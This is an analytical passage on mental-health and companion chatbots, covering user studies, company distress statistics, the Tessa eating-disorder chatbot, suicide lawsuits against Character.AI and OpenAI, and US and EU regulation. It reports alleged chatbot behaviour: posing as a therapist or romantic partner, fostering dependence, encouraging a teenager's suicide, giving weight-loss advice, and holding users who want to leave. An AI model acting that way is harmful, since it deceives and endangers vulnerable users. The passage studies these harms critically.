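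Simpler parts of a system are easier to explain truthfully. When a crisis detector makes the app show a helpline number, the company can accurately tell the user that an automatic check of their messages triggered it. The company chose the threshold and can look up the score, but it may not know why the detector scored the message so highly. In that case, the explanation should include only what the company knows.

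### Measuring autonomy and understanding

A developer can adapt several of these experiments into regular checks, using volunteers who have agreed to take part and are not in crisis.

| What to check | Task | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to leave | Compare the app's usual reply to a goodbye with a plain farewell | Messages sent afterwards, and whether people repeat that they want to go |
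| Independent judgment | Mix harmless but unsuitable suggestions with good ones | Share of unsuitable ones that people reject |
| Choice of support | Offer a human and the AI on several occasions | Whom people actually contact |
| Dependence | Ask regular users to stop for a week | Who manages it, and how sleep and social contact change |
| Understanding | Describe a new situation and ask what the app would do | Correct predictions, at once and three weeks later |

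Scoring for the last check has to allow for guessing. If everyone who doesn't know the answer to a yes-or-no question guesses at random, and *k* is the share who do know, the share of correct answers is *p* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2. So if 70% answer correctly, only 2 × 0.70 − 1 = 40% know. With four equally tempting options, the same 70% would mean 60% know. A developer who reported the raw figure for the yes-or-no version would greatly overstate how many users understand who reads their messages.

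All five checks record what people do or can work out, because people's own accounts are often unreliable. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, people said they had disclosed equally personal things to every version of the chatbot, but in the chat logs, disclosures appeared to grow fastest with the version that remembered earlier conversations. Although the count was exploratory, the gap is what one would expect if people don't notice how much they disclose. Shi and colleagues likewise acknowledge that saying one would choose AI is different from choosing it.

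Self-reports are still necessary because only Ruth can say whether she felt pressured, or whether she is content to spend her evenings with the app. If someone keeps chatting after saying goodbye, the log would look the same whether she gladly changed her mind or felt unable to leave. A developer should ask specific questions soon after the event, such as "Did you want to stop before you did?", and compare the answers with the log. If people say they felt free to leave but had said goodbye three times, someone should ask them what happened before deciding which record to believe.

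## Systems in use, reported harms and the laws that followed

People in an experiment use a chatbot because researchers asked them to, and most stop when the study ends. To learn about people who chose a product themselves and have used it for a year, researchers have to observe them without assigning who uses what. This evidence better reflects ordinary use, but it makes the causes of any changes much harder to establish.

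### A year with Character.AI

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Participants reported how intensively they used the chatbots, how much they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. A separate questionnaire measured psychological and social well-being.

People who used the chatbots most intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, and were then more likely to use them for companionship. Of the 331 people still using chatbots, 173 had described the relationship as some form of companionship at the start, and 217 did at the end. Some people therefore seem to come to see a chatbot as a companion without having looked for one.

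Those who used the chatbots more intensively at follow-up also spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were weak. One standard deviation more of chatbot use went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of that time went with about 0.14 of well-being. This route therefore accounts for

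0.17 × 0.14 ≈ 0.02

standard deviations of well-being, which is too little for anyone to notice. People's use at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. The researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, together with chatbot use and well-being. Chatbots may have displaced time with friends, but someone whose friends had moved away that year might equally have become unhappy and started talking to Character.AI. The researchers adjusted for well-being at the first survey, but this can't separate the two explanations, because the friends would have left after that survey.

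Almost 63% of participants didn't answer the second survey. Most had simply stopped using the website that recruited them, which probably had little to do with chatbots. But those who returned had used the chatbots less intensively at the start than those who didn't, so the study provides the least evidence about the heaviest users. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction depends on assumptions about the missing people. Participants also had to have used Character.AI for over a month, which excluded anyone who quickly gave it up.

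### Reviews and self-descriptions

Rahman and Chaudhry (2026), in *Exploring the Ethical Concerns in User Reviews of Mental Health Apps*, used software to sort 65,948 reviews of Wysa, Woebot, Youper, Sintelly and Elomia by ethical theme and rate how positive they were. The most common theme was whether the app did people good, which appeared in 21.8% of reviews, mostly favourable ones. Privacy appeared in 17.2%, transparency in 12.5% and emotional dependency in 8.3%, and comments on all three were mostly negative.

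These percentages are unreliable because of how the software assigned themes. It grouped words that often occur together into 35 topics, then matched the topics to ethical principles. It matched a topic made up of words such as "anxiety", "depression" and "panic" to explainability and transparency, and one containing "free", "pay" and "subscription" to human well-being. Some of the comments counted as complaints about transparency may therefore come from people who only mentioned their panic attacks.

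Even with better sorting, the reviewers wouldn't be typical users. People review an app when they feel strongly about it, and someone who has become too ill or isolated to care about an app probably doesn't write a review. Reviews are more useful for finding problems than for counting them. For example, some reviewers reported trouble deleting old conversations, which a developer can fix without knowing how many other users were affected.

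Asking people directly whether they are dependent raises a different problem, because it is unclear what they mean by the word. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, questioned 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used general-purpose chatbots at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent still tended to disagree with the statements in existing dependence scales, such as that they could not bear to lose access.

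Participants mostly described habit, saving effort, and letting chatbots handle their learning, decisions or emotions. One felt unable to make a decision without talking to a chatbot first. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, so a developer who looked for dependence only among such users would have missed nearly all the participants. However, a programmer who feels out of practice may still be able to stop using the chatbot easily.

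The 74 can't be used to estimate how common dependence is among young people, because Milton and colleagues recruited through a newsletter for Microsoft interns and a paid survey site, both of which probably reach unusually keen users of technology. The dependent group used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, but session length did not significantly distinguish them. Causation could again run in either direction, since frequent use may weaken people's confidence in their own judgment, but people with little confidence may also ask more often.

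### What companies count

Developers can see every conversation, so their counts avoid some of these gaps. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gave the company's first estimates for three kinds of distress.

| Possible sign | Share of users in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including suicidal thoughts |
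| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change such figures. Suppose that software flags a share *f* of users, that it catches a share *s* of those who are really in danger, and that it wrongly flags a share *e* of everyone else. The true share in danger is then

*p* = (*f* − *e*) / (*s* − *e*).

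If *f* is 0.15% and *s* is 80% (an invented figure), the true share is about 0.175% when the software wrongly flags one person in 10,000, but only 0.063% when it wrongly flags one in 1,000. Bentley and colleagues cite an estimate of about 1.2 million people a week, which would become 1.4 million or 500,000 respectively, unless OpenAI has already corrected for such errors. None of these totals measures how many people ChatGPT made worse, because people think about suicide whether or not they use a chatbot.

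In October 2026 OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT, which 凤凰网 summarises from Reuters. Teenagers used it for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours without stopping. When a reminder to take a break appeared, nearly half of users paused or left within five minutes. OpenAI takes this as a sign that its measures work, but many long conversations would have ended soon anyway. The company could measure the reminder's effect by withholding it from a random share of conversations and comparing the two groups.

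### Tessa and the eating-disorder helpline

An individual case can sometimes show which decision led to a harm, though not how common that harm is. Tessa was a scripted chatbot that taught a short course on body image. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, published in 2022. Women who used Tessa became less preoccupied with their weight and shape than women on a waiting list.

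The US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) offered Tessa to the public. In spring 2023 the charity announced that it would close its telephone helpline, whose staff had recently voted to form a union. At the end of May the activist Sharon Maxwell reported that Tessa had given her weight-loss advice. Such advice can be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, even if it might be unremarkable in a fitness app. NEDA took Tessa offline and acknowledged that the program might have given harmful information.

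NEDA and Cass, the company that ran the software, disagreed about responsibility. Cass had added a feature that answered questions with generative AI. NEDA said it had not known about or approved the change, while Cass's chief executive said the contract allowed it. NEDA also denied that Tessa was a replacement for the helpline.

The most important decision was therefore who could change the product and what they had to test first. The trial gave good evidence about the scripted version, but that evidence no longer applied once software could write new replies. If a contract had required NEDA's written approval and new test conversations before any change, those conversations would probably have exposed the fault, since one person found it just by talking to the chatbot.

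Intended use also played a part. Tessa's course helps prevent eating disorders in women at risk, but it wasn't designed for people who were already ill. Whatever NEDA intended, some of them were likely to try Tessa when they learned that the helpline was closing.

### Two lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, after the suicide of her 14-year-old son. She alleged that he had become dependent on its chatbots and that they had posed as a real person, a romantic partner and a licensed psychotherapist. The company denied the allegations and pointed to safety features it had added. It also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as free speech.

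In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed, including claims about the app's design. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The ruling did not decide whether the claims were true, and in January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no court has found that the app caused the boy's death.

Character.AI at first let teenagers hold open-ended conversations with characters designed to form relationships, without a reliable check on their age. In November 2025, it stopped under-18s from having such conversations. This shows that excluding teenagers was technically possible and that the company could survive doing it, though it doesn't prove that an earlier ban would have saved this boy.

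The best-known case against OpenAI is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which the parents of a 16-year-old filed in August 2025 after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns* reports that they also accuse the company of "intentionally" weakening its safeguards against self-harm beforehand. In an amended complaint, they allege that OpenAI had replaced an instruction to refuse conversations about suicide with one to keep the user talking. OpenAI denies responsibility. It told the court that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had got around its protections in breach of OpenAI's terms.

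Even if the allegation about the instructions is correct, they weren't necessarily a bad decision. Continuing the conversation leaves room for questions about danger and suggestions of someone to call. It becomes dangerous if the model's replies get worse as the conversation goes on, and OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could deteriorate this way. A company that instructs a model to keep talking therefore needs to test it over many turns before release, and the court may hear evidence about how thoroughly OpenAI did so.

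OpenAI announced changes soon after the lawsuit. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that reason before answering, which OpenAI says apply safety guidelines more consistently. Companies often improve products after an accident, and doing so is weak evidence that they were negligent before.

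More cases have followed. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court has combined a number of them into one proceeding. The company asks people to reserve judgment because, it says, first filings often leave out important circumstances. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames the chatbot's design for her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, an organisation that represents families and users, filed three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, it is still unsettled whether the law can hold the developer responsible.

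The same month, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are much weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be. The number of lawsuits also depends on publicity and lawyers' interest as well as harm, and it leaves out any benefits, because someone whom a chatbot talked out of suicide has no reason to sue.

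### Who else should know

Ruth's request that her app tell nobody resembles the real case of Sophie Rottenberg. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Rottenberg, who died at 29, told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. An alert might have brought in people who were ready to help. But she may have confided in ChatGPT because it would not alert anyone. If so, she might not have confided in a chatbot known to send alerts.

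In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact who could receive a notification if the user might need support. Users opt in, so this works like a simple advance directive. Parents can already receive safety notifications about a teenager's linked account.

Testers have questioned whether the parental alerts work. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, but the conversations triggered no alerts. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to activate after accounts are linked, and that most of the tests may have finished before then. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of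 conversations on sensitive subjects.

Even if OpenAI's account is correct, parents may believe that an alert system is running when it isn't. An "alerts are not active yet" notice would easily fix that part of the problem. The longer delay that Common Sense Media describes would be much more serious, because a teenager in danger may not be able to wait weeks for help.

Alerts also need people to act on them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a very small team is assigned to review millions of ChatGPT messages and can't keep up. If so, OpenAI's early decision about how many reviewers to hire limits the protection it can offer, however accurate its detector becomes.

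### Duties in American state law

Lawmakers had little research to draw on. *AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies published between 2013 and 2024. Only six dealt with legal or regulatory compliance, and seven checked their systems for bias. American states began to pass laws anyway, and five laws enacted in 2025 show the main kinds of duty that states have imposed.

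| State | Duty | Principle it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Tell users of AI companions at the start, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human | Intelligibility |
| California | Have a published protocol for suicidal users before offering a companion chatbot | Well-being |
| Utah | Don't sell or share what users write to a mental health chatbot, with limited exceptions, or use it to target advertisements | Autonomy |
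| Nevada | Don't claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care | Intelligibility |
| Illinois | Don't offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it | Well-being |

The laws also overlap. New York requires companion services to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to a crisis service. Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI before first use, after a week's absence, and whenever a user asks.

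None of the five laws requires a company to show that its chatbot works equally well for different groups or in different languages, so a company could comply with all of them while its chatbot misses danger in messages written in Spanish. Lawmakers may have found inclusiveness harder to write as a rule because anyone can check whether a disclosure is on the screen, while testing for equal quality takes hundreds of conversations per group and an agreed limit on how much quality can differ between groups.

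The disclosure duties are easy to enforce but may do little. People who know they are talking to a machine can still believe its flattery or grow attached to it, and few of them would see a reminder that appears every three hours. If OpenAI's figures are right, fewer than one in 50 teenage ChatGPT users would ever see one. Milton and colleagues criticise the legal focus on long sessions, because the people in their survey who felt dependent stood out for how often they used a chatbot. A law based on this evidence would use visits per day as its measure, although some people visit often for everyday tasks, such as checking recipes, and need no warning.

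Requiring crisis protocols is more promising, but its value depends on the protocol. A chatbot that shows a telephone number after any mention of death might satisfy the wording of the law while irritating bereaved users and missing people who only hint that they are in danger. California will require companies to report each year how many crisis referrals they made, starting in July 2027. That number will rise both when a company finds more people in danger and when it raises more false alarms, so regulators will need an independent sample of conversations to interpret it.

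California defines a companion chatbot largely by what it can do, such as sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition may therefore cover general-purpose chatbots that their makers never marketed as companions, which rules based on intended purpose can miss. Companies will probably dispute how far it extends. California also lets injured users sue, which provides some of the redress that WHO's principle of accountability calls for.

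### The FDA and the European Union

The FDA regulates mental health apps only if they are intended for diagnosis or treatment. It has cleared some that offer fixed exercises, including Rejoyn, which adults taking antidepressants can use alongside a clinician's care. A company with a generative chatbot could also apply for clearance, but it would have to show that the chatbot is safe even though nobody can read its replies in advance.

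Another federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has looked at products without medical claims. In 2025 it opened an investigation into how chatbot companies measure harm to children and teenagers, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. The investigation may at least reveal what the companies knew and when.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both general-purpose and purpose-built systems. Providers must make sure that people know they are dealing with AI unless this is obvious. The Act also prohibits using manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, and exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. Both prohibitions apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

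The requirement of significant harm affects which designs the Act prohibits. A companion app that hints it has one more thing to say may keep someone for an extra minute, which is hardly significant harm. The same trick used every night might seriously harm a lonely teenager, but a regulator would need evidence of the cumulative effect, which short experiments don't provide. Under the Act's preamble, the prohibitions should not affect lawful psychological treatment that meets medical standards, so a therapist's ordinary encouragement remains permitted.

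A therapy chatbot that needs an outside assessment as a medical device also counts as high-risk under the Act. Its provider has to manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and examine the training data for bias. The bias requirement comes closer to a duty of inclusiveness than anything in the five American laws. But as in the United States, the heavier duties depend on a medical purpose, which a general-purpose chatbot doesn't have.

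The Act is stricter in the workplace, where it bans AI that infers employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's guidelines, general monitoring of stress doesn't qualify for the exception. The stress tool that worried the Swiss insurance employees read heart activity and typing, so an employer in the EU probably couldn't introduce its monitoring version.

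### Whether to ban AI therapy

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the states that had banned them by November 2026: Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. These bans vary in scope. Nevada restricts what companies may claim and forbids them to program a system to provide care that a person would need a licence to give. Illinois also restricts licensed professionals, who may use AI for administrative and certain supporting tasks but may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions or mental states.

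Supporters of bans apply the reasoning behind licensing therapists to chatbots. People in distress are poorly placed to judge whether a treatment is any good, so the state checks a therapist's training beforehand and can revoke the licence later, but chatbots have no licence to revoke. No developer has shown the FDA that a chatbot is safe and effective for mental health care, and most trials excluded the people in greatest danger. Drug companies must produce such evidence before selling a medicine, and supporters of bans see no reason to be more lenient with software that talks to suicidal people.

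The principle of intelligibility also supports a ban on claiming to be a therapist. People who read the word "therapist" reasonably expect training, confidentiality and a duty of care. If a persona has none of these, the label misleads users even when the advice is sound. Requiring a company to drop the label deprives hardly anyone of useful help.

Opponents of bans reply that many people would otherwise have nobody to turn to. Therapists are scarce and expensive, and some users would never tell a human what they tell a chatbot. Bans also don't stop people from typing the same message into ChatGPT. The company behind Ash made this argument after it stopped offering the app in Illinois, complaining that the law had shut out purpose-built products but not general chatbots. The company has an obvious commercial interest, but it is right that a rule aimed at products called therapy won't stop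 people from using other products in the same way.

The two objections partly weaken each other. People who can turn to ChatGPT instead still have access to AI support, so any harm depends on how much worse the substitute is for them. ChatMind did not reduce symptoms significantly more than ChatGPT in the one trial that compared them. In K-Bench, instructing models to act as counsellors did not make them safer on average, and in the Singapore tests general-purpose chatbots did much better than companion products. Calling general-purpose chatbots simply untested is therefore misleading. Users who move from a therapy app to a leading general-purpose chatbot may come to little harm, but a move to a companion app could harm them considerably.

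They could still lose protections that tests of replies and symptoms don't measure, such as stricter privacy or a clinician who reads the alerts. This is the best argument against the Illinois law in its present form. Therabot produced some of the strongest trial results so far while staff read its replies and stepped in when something went wrong. A licensed therapist in Illinois could not offer patients a similar service, because the law forbids AI from holding therapeutic conversations, even under supervision. Read literally, the rule on detecting mental states might also stop a clinic from using software to flag signs of suicide risk in clients' messages.

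Illinois exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. The exemption protects workbooks and meditation recordings, but it also gives companies a reason to rename their products. A chatbot renamed a "wellness guide" could give the same replies as before with fewer warnings and less clinical involvement, because those safeguards would suggest that it offered therapy. Regulators would have to examine how people use a product and the replies it gives, which takes more work than reading its advertisements.

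A narrower law could ban unsupported claims and unsupervised treatment, while letting licensed clinicians use chatbots if they monitor and report on their safety. It would keep most of the protection for patients who think they are receiving care and allow researchers to collect the evidence that supporters of bans say is missing. It would not protect people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot. Protecting them requires rules for how a system responds in a crisis, such as California's protocol, that apply regardless of what the company calls its product.

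Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could now collect. The Nevada and Illinois bans began in 2025, before most of the others, so researchers can compare changes in each state with changes over the same period in similar states without a ban. They could ask former users of therapy apps where they went instead, and count calls to crisis lines and new requests for human therapy. If most people moved to companion apps or stopped seeking help, the case for bans would be much weaker. Opponents would have to explain how the bans had harmed users if most moved to clinicians, or if they moved to general-purpose chatbots and crises did not increase.
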